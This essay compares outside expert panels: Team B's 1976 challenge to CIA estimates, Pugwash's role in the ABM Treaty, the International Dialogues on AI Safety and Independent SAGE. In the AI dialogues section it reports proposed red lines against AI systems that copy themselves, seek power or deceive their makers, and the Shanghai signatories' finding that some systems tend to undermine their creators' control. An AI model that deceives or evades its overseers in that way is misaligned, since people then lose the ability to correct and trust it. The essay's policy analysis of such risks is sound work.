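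The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and a CIA study dated February 1976 had reviewed ten years of estimates. The board's executive secretary later described the study as so damning that Bush had to accept the proposal. Bush's top analysts still argued against it, but he checked with the White House and approved it on 26 May in a note that began "Let her fly!!" Cahn connects the decision with the Republican primaries, in which Ford was struggling to hold off Ronald Reagan. In March, under attack from conservatives, Ford had stopped using the word détente for his policy of easing relations with Moscow.

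Bush and the board settled on three outside teams, which would work from the same raw data as the official drafters, or "Team A". One team examined Soviet air defences, one missile accuracy, and one strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the team on objectives, which Pipes led.

Accounts differ on who chose Team B's ten members. Pipes says that the CIA recruited him without the board, that he took two names from the agency's list and proposed the others himself, and that the agency turned down two more of his candidates. The Senate committee found that board members actively helped select the team. No one disputes that the members were chosen for their views. Team B's own report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), describes them as "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. They included Graham and Paul Nitze, a former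 deputy secretary of defence. At least two members, Air Force general Jasper Welch and Paul Wolfowitz of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, were still government employees.

Before accepting, Pipes asked CIA officials whether his team should judge between competing views or argue for one. They told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make the strongest case he could. The team had twelve weeks. Members could see whatever the official drafters saw and ask for more, though they had to read the most sensitive papers at CIA headquarters.

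Team B searched old estimates, some from the early 1960s, for recurring mistakes instead of writing an alternative estimate. The Senate committee later criticised this decision because Bush and the board had agreed that the team would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Pipes answered that no official had set him any such limit, and that a group about to dissolve would achieve little by correcting one year's estimate if the same habits caused errors in the next. His argument is good, but the decision left officials without two full estimates to compare.

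The two sides exchanged drafts in October and met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. The agency sent junior analysts to defend its draft against generals, ambassadors and professors. According to Pipes, one question from Team B left the first analyst open-mouthed and unable to speak.

On 21 December Bush signed the official estimate, which said the Soviet Union was striving for the ability to fight and survive a nuclear war and emerge in a better position than the United States. The State Department's intelligence chief added a dissent saying that this exaggerated the threat, while the Air Force's intelligence chief thought the estimate was still far too mild. Pipes credits his team with the tougher wording and says the October draft had hardly changed from earlier years. Howard Stoertz, who led the official drafters, replied in a letter to the same magazine that estimates had become more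 pessimistic over several years because the Soviet build-up continued, and that in 1976 the drafters had adopted only some of the B Teams' points. Team B's own report had acknowledged this shift, crediting the estimates of the previous two years with "a more realistic view" of the build-up. The team probably hardened the text, but the estimates were already becoming more pessimistic before it met.

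### The leaks and the private committee

Bush and the board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, had ordered secrecy. On 20 October the *Boston Globe* described the exercise and named some of the members, but other newspapers ignored the story. A front-page article in the *New York Times* on 26 December, less than two months after Jimmy Carter won the presidential election, made Team B famous. The Senate committee never established who was responsible for the leaks, but Cahn traces the *Globe* story to at least one member of Team B. Bush himself spoke to the *Times* reporter before the December article, and so did Pipes, whom a senior CIA official had encouraged to do so.

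Readers learned Team B's conclusion but could not see its evidence, because the report stayed secret until 1992, when Cahn obtained its release after suing under the Freedom of Information Act. For almost sixteen years, hardly anyone outside government could check the argument. The physicists who studied beam weapons later accepted a security review so that outsiders could check theirs. Independent SAGE, a rival panel to the British government's advisers on Covid-19, worked in public, which also let outsiders check its argument.

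The Committee on the Present Danger began separately from Team B. Nitze, Richard Allen, Eugene Rostow and two others agreed to form it in March 1976, two months before Bush approved the Team B exercise. They delayed the launch until after the election so that neither party could exploit it. Nitze was therefore helping to write a secret assessment of Soviet aims while preparing a public campaign about them. The committee's founding statement warned of a "Soviet drive for dominance based upon an unparalleled military buildup". Pipes joined the committee's executive early in 1977 and wrote two of its main statements. William Van Cleave, another member of Team B, also took a leading role.

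The committee held press conferences, commissioned opinion polls and published figures on the nuclear balance. It particularly opposed SALT II, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that Carter wanted to conclude with Moscow. In July 1977 Pipes made the central claim in a magazine article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". He could not cite the secret files, but readers knew from the newspapers that he had seen them, which must have made him hard to contradict.

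Reagan was a member of the committee. By Pipes's count, so were nearly thirty of the officials Reagan chose for high posts in his first weeks as President. Allen became national security adviser, Pipes joined the National Security Council staff, and Nitze also served in the administration, so committee members could now make the policies they had been recommending.

It is harder to say how far either group caused the arms build-up that followed. Pipes himself thought Team B had mostly stated what many people were thinking but did not dare to say. Carter's administration had also hardened its position before Reagan took office, adopting a nuclear strategy in 1980 meant to let the United States keep fighting a long war after a Soviet first strike.

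### What the official reviewers found

In February 1977 the intelligence community's own staff drafted a review of Team B's work, after rereading the relevant estimates since 1960. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) was harsh about the team's alternative view of Soviet aims, calling it "asserted, not documented". But the reviewers upheld much of the criticism of the estimates:

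- Estimators had neglected "soft" data, such as Soviet military writings, which need interpretation, in favour of "hard" data such as satellite photographs.
- They had engaged in mirror-imaging. They expected Moscow to settle for rough equality in missiles, although material already available showed that it had dropped the idea of assured destruction in the mid-1960s.
- In several recent estimates, only about half of the judgements that compared Soviet with American strength had reasonable support.

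The reviewers found no good evidence for Team B's suggestion that analysts had played down the threat to suit policymakers. They attributed the low forecasts of the late 1960s to mistaken assumptions about when Soviet missile programmes would end.

These admissions are better evidence for Team B than anything its supporters wrote, because they came from the people it was attacking. One official, whose comments survive in a CIA file, wanted a deeper study of Soviet objectives and thought it would need outside scholars. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) goes further, crediting Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat.

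The Senate committee reported a year after the staff review. It called outside criticism of the estimates legitimate and some of Team B's points valid, but concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Pipes complained that the drafter of the committee's report had only recently retired from the CIA and had relied on the agency's liaison officer. But the committee let Pipes, Nitze and Graham read the classified draft, and revised it after they objected. Wallop's complaint is harder to answer, because the committee had declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, and he did not see how anyone could rate an estimate without asking whether it was accurate.

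### The forecasts and the later evidence

Wallop's question is easier to answer now than it was in 1978. The later evidence in this table comes from Cahn and Prados.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire, a new Soviet bomber | Perhaps 600 built by early 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 in 1984 |
| Defence against missiles | Mobile equipment and existing anti-aircraft missiles could together give a significant capability | No such capability appeared |
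| Economic limits | The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to restrain strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Purchases of military hardware were almost flat from 1976 to 1981, a CIA official testified |
| Timing of the threat | A shorter-term threat might peak in about 1980 to 1983 | In the mid-1980s the agencies halved their estimate of the accuracy of the most dangerous Soviet missiles |

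The Backfire forecast is the clearest test because it gave a number and a date, and it was about two and a half times too high. The warning about the early 1980s is harder to judge. It contributed to the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period when Soviet missiles could supposedly destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that even the theoretical capability for such an attack would probably have brought Moscow no political gain, because the outcome would have been so uncertain and the remaining American forces so strong. It also finds that Team B's conclusions influenced later official estimates of Soviet intentions.

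No evidence could have refuted some of the team's reasoning. Members found no sign that the Soviet Union had a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and suggested that this could mean it had already deployed one. Pipes argued similarly in 1986. When Stoertz suggested that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on the claim that Moscow expected to win a nuclear war, Pipes replied that Soviet writers now boasted less because the publicity about Team B had shown their leaders how much harm the boasting did abroad. He added, more reasonably, that the build-up itself had continued.

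Team B's claims about doctrine were better supported, since the staff reviewers agreed that Moscow had rejected assured destruction. But generals who plan to win a war if one comes may not think it worth starting. The team translated the title of an eighteenth-century Russian military treatise as "the science of conquest" and cited it as proof of an offensive outlook. Raymond Garthoff, a specialist at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the phrase means the science of winning, which armies everywhere study.

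The official estimators also made mistakes, and like Team B they did not foresee the Soviet collapse. Before the correction, they had put the burden of Soviet military spending at about half its real level. Team B had the corrected figure and still dismissed the idea that the cost might matter. By the late 1980s, American military authorities put the burden at 15 to 17 per cent of output.

### The case for one-sided critics

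Senator Daniel Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that if the purpose was to learn why the estimates had been too low, it made sense to ask people who had always thought they were. Committees tend towards agreement, and critics with a definite view can make them defend assumptions they have stopped noticing. The staff review supports his argument, because it shows that the agencies admitted faults their procedures had not caught for years.

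His argument supports using Team B to find mistakes, but not to settle what the Soviet Union wanted. Advocates are useful to a judge who hears both sides and has not already taken one. On Soviet aims, the board commissioned no team to argue that the estimates exaggerated the threat, and it had been complaining of underestimates since 1975 when it heard Pipes's findings on 2 December. Anyone with the right clearance could check the team's specific criticisms against the old estimates, so those criticisms deserved a hearing whoever made them. The team's overall verdict was very weak evidence, because the members had held that view before they read the files.

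The teams on air defence and missile accuracy did better. The Senate committee found that they had a real exchange of views with the official analysts and clearly contributed to the work. They had the same sponsors and rules, but their questions were narrower and more technical. Less partisan members may also have helped, though the published record contains too little about them to tell.

The committee wanted outside critiques to continue, with broadly representative panels and closer supervision. Wallop feared that seeking consensus would produce more hedging, and preferred separate teams, each making its best case. The agencies moved closer to the committee's view. Stoertz wrote that by 1986 they were using outside consultants more widely, as advisers rather than competitors, and choosing them from a broader range of opinion. Competitive analysis also survived, but Pipes noted that it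 was now done inside the agencies and on a much smaller scale.

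## Scientists' talks between rival states: Pugwash and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some Cold War experts met with their Soviet counterparts, unlike Team B and the CIA's estimators, who argued about what Soviet leaders believed without consulting anyone in Moscow. In these unofficial talks, known as track two, participants can raise ideas that would seem like offers if a diplomat mentioned them, and either government can disown what they say.

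Participants first try to agree in private on technical facts, such as whether a weapon would work and how the other side could defeat it. They then try to persuade their own governments. Their agreement achieves little if those governments won't listen, so organisers look for people with good government connections. But these people usually have the most to lose by contradicting their government.

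In *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), Guest, Aird and Heide drew on earlier talks of this kind to advise organisers of meetings about AI, which they considered a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. Heide was helping to organise the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so the report was not a detached assessment. It bears the same date as that meeting's statement, 31 October 2023.

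### Pugwash and the argument against missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in 1957, when 22 scientists and scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They attended as individuals rather than as government delegates. The best-studied claim for the conferences' influence concerns the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences.

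In the early 1960s some American scientists with experience of weapons policy came to think that such defences would speed up the arms race. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. A country deters attack by being able to retaliate with 100 warheads.
2. Its rival builds a defence. Nobody can test the defence in a real war, so the country's planners cautiously assume that it would stop half of the warheads, and they double their force to 200.
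3. In fact the defence stops only a tenth, so 180 warheads would arrive. The rival has paid for a shield and now faces more destruction than before.

In a crisis, missile defences would also give both sides more reason to fire first, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike.

Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann made this case to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. It had little effect at first, because the Soviet participants saw defence as plainly good. Later that year Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general who attended Pugwash meetings, published an article in favour of missile defences. The discussion continued in a smaller Soviet-American group, whose leading members included the Harvard biochemist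 Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

By 1967 the argument had become American policy. At a summit that June, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. A month later Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote secretly to the party leadership, urging it to accept the American offer to limit defences. The leaders refused to let him publish an article on the subject. Official talks began in 1969, and the treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each.

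### Whether the scientists brought about the treaty

Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in a 1992 article in *International Organization*. In his account, American strategists and scientists developed a theory of arms control, persuaded officials in Washington, and passed it on to the Soviet Union through Pugwash and other contacts. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty then made the theory binding on both countries.

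Matthew Evangelista looked more closely at the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using memoirs, interviews and documents that became available after the Cold War. He argued that the centralised Soviet system made it hard for outsiders to reach the leaders, but gave great influence to those who did, because the leaders could change policy without persuading a legislature. Senior members of the Academy of Sciences were among the few people with that access.

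The rival explanation is that cost and strategy would have produced the treaty anyway. Adding warheads was generally cheaper than adding defences to stop them. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on a system around Moscow but stopped well short of its planned size. The United States decided in September 1967 to deploy its own system, and its lead in radar and computing gave Soviet leaders good reason to want a limit. Support for missile defence was also weak in the United States, where the Senate split 50 to 50 in August 1969 over whether to block deployment.

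The official staff review of Team B gives another reason for doubt. If the review was right that Moscow had already dropped the idea of assured destruction, Soviet leaders signed the treaty without believing much of the theory the American scientists had been teaching.

Cost alone does not explain the change, because missile defences were already expensive when Kosygin refused to limit them. But the United States decided to deploy defences three months after his refusal, so the timing is as consistent with hard bargaining as with persuasion. Sakharov's letter is good evidence that the argument had reached a leading Soviet scientist, since he wrote it privately and at the time. But he took no part in Pugwash, and his letter doesn't show that any leader changed his mind. The scientists' strongest claim to credit is for the idea of limiting defences at all, which struck Kosygin as perverse.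 Money and American competition probably influenced the decision to sign at least as much as the scientists did.

Admirers of Pugwash often credit it with more influence. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* calls the conferences influential in achieving the ABM Treaty, two other nuclear treaties and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and presents the AI dialogues as a similar exchange. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes *Noema*, co-hosted one of those dialogues.

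### Who convenes and pays for the AI dialogues

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, also at Tsinghua, was once president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

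Heide and Conor McGurk worked on that meeting with FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. They later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has organised the dialogues since. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* says the forum began as a FAR.AI project and became independent in the second half of 2024.

At least some of the dialogues' funding comes from American philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, both after the first three meetings. Partner institutions that have hosted meetings include the Berggruen Institute in Venice, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in London and, in Shanghai, Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

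Several participants work for governments, though no government appoints them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, who include an official of Singapore's media and technology regulator and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the four. The share of signatories based in China rose from 4 of 19 at the first meeting to 13 of 24 in Beijing five months later.

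### Five meetings, from red lines to damage control

| Meeting | Place and date | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | Aman Summer Palace, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | Casa dei Tre Oci, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness agreements, safety assurance frameworks, research on verification |
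| Shanghai | July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluation, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London | Royal Society, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The participants timed the first statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened the next day. The Beijing statement was more specific and has become the best known. Its signatories wanted governments to prohibit the development of systems that cross any of five red lines:

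- copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval;
- seeking undue power or influence;
- helping people to build weapons of mass destruction;
- carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own;
- deceiving their makers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines.

A red line is only useful if somebody can tell when a developer has crossed it. Satellites could photograph the radars and launch sites covered by the ABM Treaty, but they cannot detect what an AI model is able to do. The Venice statement dealt mostly with this problem. Participants proposed international bodies to coordinate emergency responses, fuller safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways of checking developers' and states' claims about their systems. They called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that it benefits every country regardless of who pays for it,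 and suggested that rival states could cooperate on it while competing elsewhere.

In Shanghai the participants discussed deception by AI systems. They concluded that some existing systems had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and cited case studies as evidence. One of the Beijing red lines had been meant to stop developers from building such systems. The signatories now asked for compulsory evaluation and monitoring before and after release, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verify compliance.

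The London statement was the most detailed and urgent. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a report by the institute that Zhang founded, prints it in full in Chinese and English. The signatories wrote that some frontier systems could do in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They expected "non-state actors with minimal capacity" to gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They saw the same pattern unfolding more slowly in biology, where frontier systems had gone in two years from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at laboratory troubleshooting and writing protocols.

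Their proposals on cyberattacks assumed that dangerous systems already existed:

- Governments and developers should agree on levels of capability that trigger testing and, where necessary, a delay before release. A legal compact should fix these thresholds, because voluntary promises alone would not be enough.
- Developers should give verified defenders early access, so that they can repair weaknesses before a model becomes widely available.
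- The leading AI countries should each build the capacity to test models themselves, and should share information about threats across borders.

The signatories wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and limits on who can use the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets. They were especially worried about open-weight models, because anyone can download them and their release can't be undone. They recommended removing hazardous biological information from these models' training data, but acknowledged that this would only slow the spread of dangerous knowledge.

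The London statement does not use the term "red line". Two years after asking governments to forbid systems that enable cyberattacks, many of the same scientists were advising them on how to limit the damage. This change seems realistic, but it also suggests that the Beijing proposal had not restrained developers.

Like Team B's forecast for the Backfire bomber, the forecast about cyberattacks sets a date, April 2027, but it gives no number. Readers will be able to argue over what counts as "minimal capacity" and which state-level capabilities the signatories meant.

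### Traces in official texts

Zhang made the largest claim for the dialogues' influence. In FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he said that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference when forming policies and regulations. He was a convener, and he named no policy or regulation. IDAIS also reports that participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and that those in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". If so, the dialogues got the hearing that track two organisers hope for. But this account comes from the hosts, and polite enthusiasm is weak evidence of influence, as the thank-you letters to the Citizens' Advisory Council showed.

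The closest resemblance is in a Chinese text of July 2026, the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. CCTV News published its fifteen points as *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明* (2026). One point is that advances in frontier AI threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, communications and transport. The statement also calls for human control of AI, action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and international crisis management and emergency response. The London signatories had written about most of these dangers three months earlier, and the Venice signatories had proposed emergency arrangements in 2024.

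None of the fifteen points in the chair's statement mentions the dialogues, and its remedies differ from those in the London statement. It asks leading companies to be prudent and add guardrails, but it proposes no capability thresholds or legal compact and does not address biological misuse. It calls open-source development an important path to sharing AI's benefits, provided that developers act responsibly, while the London signatories wanted testing and possible delays before the release of the most capable open-weight models. Chinese officials appear to have shared the scientists' alarm about cyberattacks without adopting the proposals that would burden Chinese developers most. They could easily have become alarmed independently, since both groups were watching the same models improve.

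The timing weakens the case further. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies the risk of losing control of AI, quotes President Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". It also traces China's willingness to discuss AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue.

Other official texts provide even less evidence. IISD, an institute that reports on UN meetings, recorded that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities for AI governance in July 2026, but "red line" is an ordinary diplomatic phrase. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from November, credits "policymakers, researchers, and AI companies" with laying the groundwork for cooperation, a description that could refer to almost anybody.

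The people who signed IDAIS statements are easier to trace in later policy discussions than the statements' wording. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names three signatories: Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, Hu Naying of the Chinese industry ministry's institute and Ong Chen Hui of the Singaporean regulator. Two other signatories are Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises on AI governance, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by Xue's own institute, reports that both spoke on 30 April 2026 at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. The dialogues may well have helped these people to know and trust one another. To show an effect on policy, though, a historian would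 need a government draft or memorandum that used one of the statements, just as one would for Reagan's missile defence speech.

### Whether the Chinese participants can speak freely

A critic can object that the Chinese signatories cannot contradict their state. Most of them work at state universities or state-backed laboratories, and an official who knows this will hesitate to treat their agreement as an independent opinion. The London statement partly supports this objection. Its signatories wrote about hackers and terrorists acting outside government control but did not complain about attacks by states, on which Chinese and American participants would have found it much harder to agree. The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory attended the 2025 meeting that his laboratory co-hosted. Two of his researchers are listed as signatories but he is not, though he may have had any number of reasons.

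The usual reply is that track two talks need people close to power. The Soviet scientists at Pugwash also depended on their state's approval, and an argument could reach the Soviet leadership only through people like them. For a Western official, a Chinese dean's signature is therefore weak evidence that a claim about AI is true, but fairly good evidence that the Chinese state will tolerate the claim, which can be useful to know before a negotiation. Laboratories elsewhere can check the technical claims independently, for example by testing whether models deceive their operators.

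Some people also signed against their commercial interests. The head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese frontier developer, and ByteDance's head of research both signed the Beijing red lines, which would have restricted their own products. But neither gave up anything by signing, because nobody could enforce the lines.

### Whether the Western participants represent their field

The Western signatories include many of the best-known people who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, had warned of this publicly, and Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks lead organisations that exist largely to reduce the danger. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta is on the first four lists of signatories. The organisers also sign their own statements, and the 31 signatories from Venice include four Safe AI Forum staff, the head of FAR.AI and the president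 of the Berggruen Institute.

This is a milder version of the problem with Team B, though the participants are somewhat more varied than that comparison suggests. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, signed the first statement. The chair of a European standards committee and Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, signed in Venice. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed twice. The London meeting dealt with the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology, which also concerns many specialists who doubt that AI will escape human control.

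The organisers could answer that they wanted to find out whether worried scientists in rival countries could agree on the same measures, not to survey the profession. The five statements show that such scientists could agree. A sceptical official still has good reason to ask what a researcher who disagreed would have said at the meetings. The dialogues publish only consensus statements, so readers cannot see which proposals the participants argued over or abandoned.

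### Whether private talks confuse official ones

Governments also worry that a private proposal can look like an official offer, especially when some of the people making it hold official posts. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, and Hu works for an institute that answers to a ministry. A government could also encourage private talks to appear cooperative while avoiding commitments.

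For most of their history, the dialogues had few official talks to confuse. The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for the next two years, according to *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), an article on how the two countries could work together on AI safety. The Venice, Shanghai and London meetings all fell within that gap, when scientists were among the few people from the two countries still discussing the subject together. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks, so the risk that the scientists' dialogues will confuse them is now more serious.

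Publishing each statement reduces that risk, because both governments can read what the participants agreed. But the two versions of the London statement differ. The English text refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These figures are rhetorical, so the mismatch is probably harmless, but a difference in the footnote defining "non-state actors" matters more. The English term covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that are able and willing to misuse AI, whereas the Chinese term covers those who act without a government's authorisation. A private hacking company under contract to a ministry would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one, and official negotiators would have to settle that difference before they could use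 the text.

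## Independent SAGE and the British government's official science advisers

In May 2020, during the first wave of the Covid-19 pandemic, former government chief scientist David King set up Independent SAGE, a private panel to rival the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the official committee advising British ministers. Team B had also competed with official experts, but at the CIA's invitation and with access to the agency's files. King's panel was uninvited and took its case to the public in live broadcasts.

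### How the official group worked

The British government convenes SAGE in civil emergencies and picks experts to suit each one. For Covid-19 it first met on 22 January 2020 under Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, with England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, as co-chair. It met 105 times over the next two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed, mostly without pay. Hallett (2025), chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic, explains in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that participants debated the evidence, while observers from government departments were supposed to speak only to clarify a point or ask a question. The group answered the government's questions with a consensus view of the science and left policy to ministers.

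The public could see almost none of this. The government had never published the names of SAGE's members before the pandemic, according to *Covid-19’s rebel scientists*, Clarke's October 2021 feature in the medical journal *BMJ*. Details of its meetings came out only after an emergency had ended. Vallance said in April 2020 that this protected the scientists from public pressure and kept them safe, according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact. But ministers kept telling the public they were "following the science", and nobody outside could check what the science was.

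On 24 April the *Guardian* revealed that Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief political adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. Vallance replied that Downing Street officials listened in and occasionally asked questions. According to the BMJ's news report *Covid-19*, he could not rule out that Cummings gave the Prime Minister his own opinion. Downing Street staff had attended regularly since 20 February, according to *Bespoke science*, a study of temporary advisory committees in the pandemic.

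A political adviser's presence at SAGE meetings is not necessarily bad. Freedman (2020), in *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency*, argued that SAGE's early advice suited the government, so ministers accepted it without examining its assumptions. He wanted politicians to question their scientists earlier and harder, while protecting the scientists' independence. Cummings might have been doing that, but while the meetings were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether he was testing the advice or steering it.

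### How David King set up a rival

David King, a former chief scientific adviser to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, told The Independent's *Coronavirus* that the official advisers were not free to speak their minds, and worried that ministers were setting them up "to be the fall guys". He recruited eleven other experts, mostly academics in public health, medicine, mathematics and behavioural science, and chaired their first meeting on 4 May 2020.

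Some members of Independent SAGE had also served on the official bodies. Deenan Pillay, a virologist who later became chair, had belonged to SAGE, and Susan Michie, a psychologist, was still a member of its behavioural science subgroup. By October 2021, six of the seven members of Independent SAGE's behavioural group also sat on the official one. These scientists knew how the official system worked, but emails later disclosed to the Inquiry show that officials worried about confidential papers reaching Independent SAGE.

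The scientists worked unpaid. Donations covered support costs, which Independent SAGE put at about £2,000 a month, and one appeal raised roughly £40,000 from 1,600 people. The government did not appoint the members and had no say over what they published.

They had closer ties to The Citizens, an activist group founded by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, which ran the panel's broadcasts and social media accounts and handled its press enquiries. The Citizens denied having any editorial input, and Independent SAGE also says it had none. In 2021, however, The Citizens began to describe itself as the panel's founder and "producer", and Cadwalladr wrote that the project's purpose was to challenge the government's claim to be following the science. A partner with that purpose would have had little reason to support a panel that found the government was right. Francois Balloux, a geneticist and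 critic of the panel, told Clarke that he objected to the panel presenting itself as a spontaneous movement of concerned academics, though he did not consider a political founder a problem in itself.

From June 2020 the panel held weekly briefings, where members went through the latest figures and answered questions from journalists and the public. The panel had produced 62 reports and 139 live briefings by December 2023, when it stopped most of its work without formally disbanding.

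### The dispute over reopening schools

The government planned to start reopening England's schools on 1 June 2020. On 22 May Independent SAGE published a draft report calling that date too early, and within hours the government released some of the research that SAGE had considered. Independent SAGE then consulted parents and teachers, with the help of the *BMJ* and the parenting website Mumsnet, and published its final report on 28 May.

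Much of the argument concerned R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

| | Official SAGE papers, 22 May | Independent SAGE, 22 and 28 May |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How would the education department's various plans affect the epidemic? | Is it safe to open schools on 1 June? |
| Modelling | The effect of each plan on R | A child's chance of infection, by opening date |
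| Do children spread the virus? | The evidence was "inconclusive" | Children were as likely as adults to become infected and carry it |
| Conclusion on 1 June | The government published no advice from SAGE on the date | Unsafe to open everywhere until local test-and-trace systems worked |

The Morning Star reported the official view on transmission and added that SAGE had found no sign that teachers were at greater risk than people in other jobs.

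In Independent SAGE's model, a child's chance of infection was 1.46 per cent if schools opened on 1 June, 0.72 per cent if they waited until 15 June and 0.15 per cent if they waited until September (Specialist Pharmacy Service, *Independent SAGE publishes final report*). Waiting a fortnight would therefore have spared about 7 children in every 1,000 from infection. In its press release, the panel said that delay "halves risk to children". That was accurate for infection, but a parent could easily have taken it to mean serious illness, and the full report stressed that a child's risk of dying was extremely small. The panel acknowledged in the release that closing schools also harmed children, but gave no figure for that harm.

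Independent SAGE's second press release, *Government failing to follow advice of own SAGE group in opening schools*, made the bolder claim that "R will rise above 1 according to government's own figures". The official modelling showed R increasing if schools reopened. Since R was already between 0.7 and 1, the panel reasoned that every plan SAGE had modelled was "at risk of pushing R above 1", in a passage quoted by Tes' *School openings on Monday not safe, say top scientists*. This was a fair reading, but the press release turned the risk into a forecast. An increase of 0.1 would set the epidemic growing again if R were 0.95, but would leave it shrinking if R were 0.7.

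The accusation in its title was also hard to support. Full Fact pointed out that the government had published some of the research SAGE considered but not SAGE's advice, so readers could not check whether ministers were ignoring it. The panel had better evidence for a narrower complaint, that the education department had sent the modellers several detailed plans and ministers had then chosen a different one.

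Ministers kept to the 1 June reopening date, although the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, conceded that some schools might not be ready. Many councils had already decided that opening was unsafe, according to Schools Week's *Independent SAGE*. The panel's members later said that many schools used their report to justify a delay. Some probably did, but teachers' unions had been objecting for their own reasons, and the draft report appeared only ten days before the deadline. Because schools returned partially and at different times, nobody could reliably test the panel's infection figures.

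### The confusion over the name

On the day of the draft report, Angela Rayner, deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party, confused Independent SAGE with SAGE and wrote on Twitter that SAGE had found 1 June "too soon". She accepted the correction and later deleted her posts. Euronews' *Coronavirus* (2020) made the same mistake and called King's panel a governmental advisory body, while Channel 4 News' *FactCheck* warned readers not to confuse the two. The error mattered because, to anyone who believed it, ordinary outside criticism would have looked like evidence that ministers were defying their own scientists.

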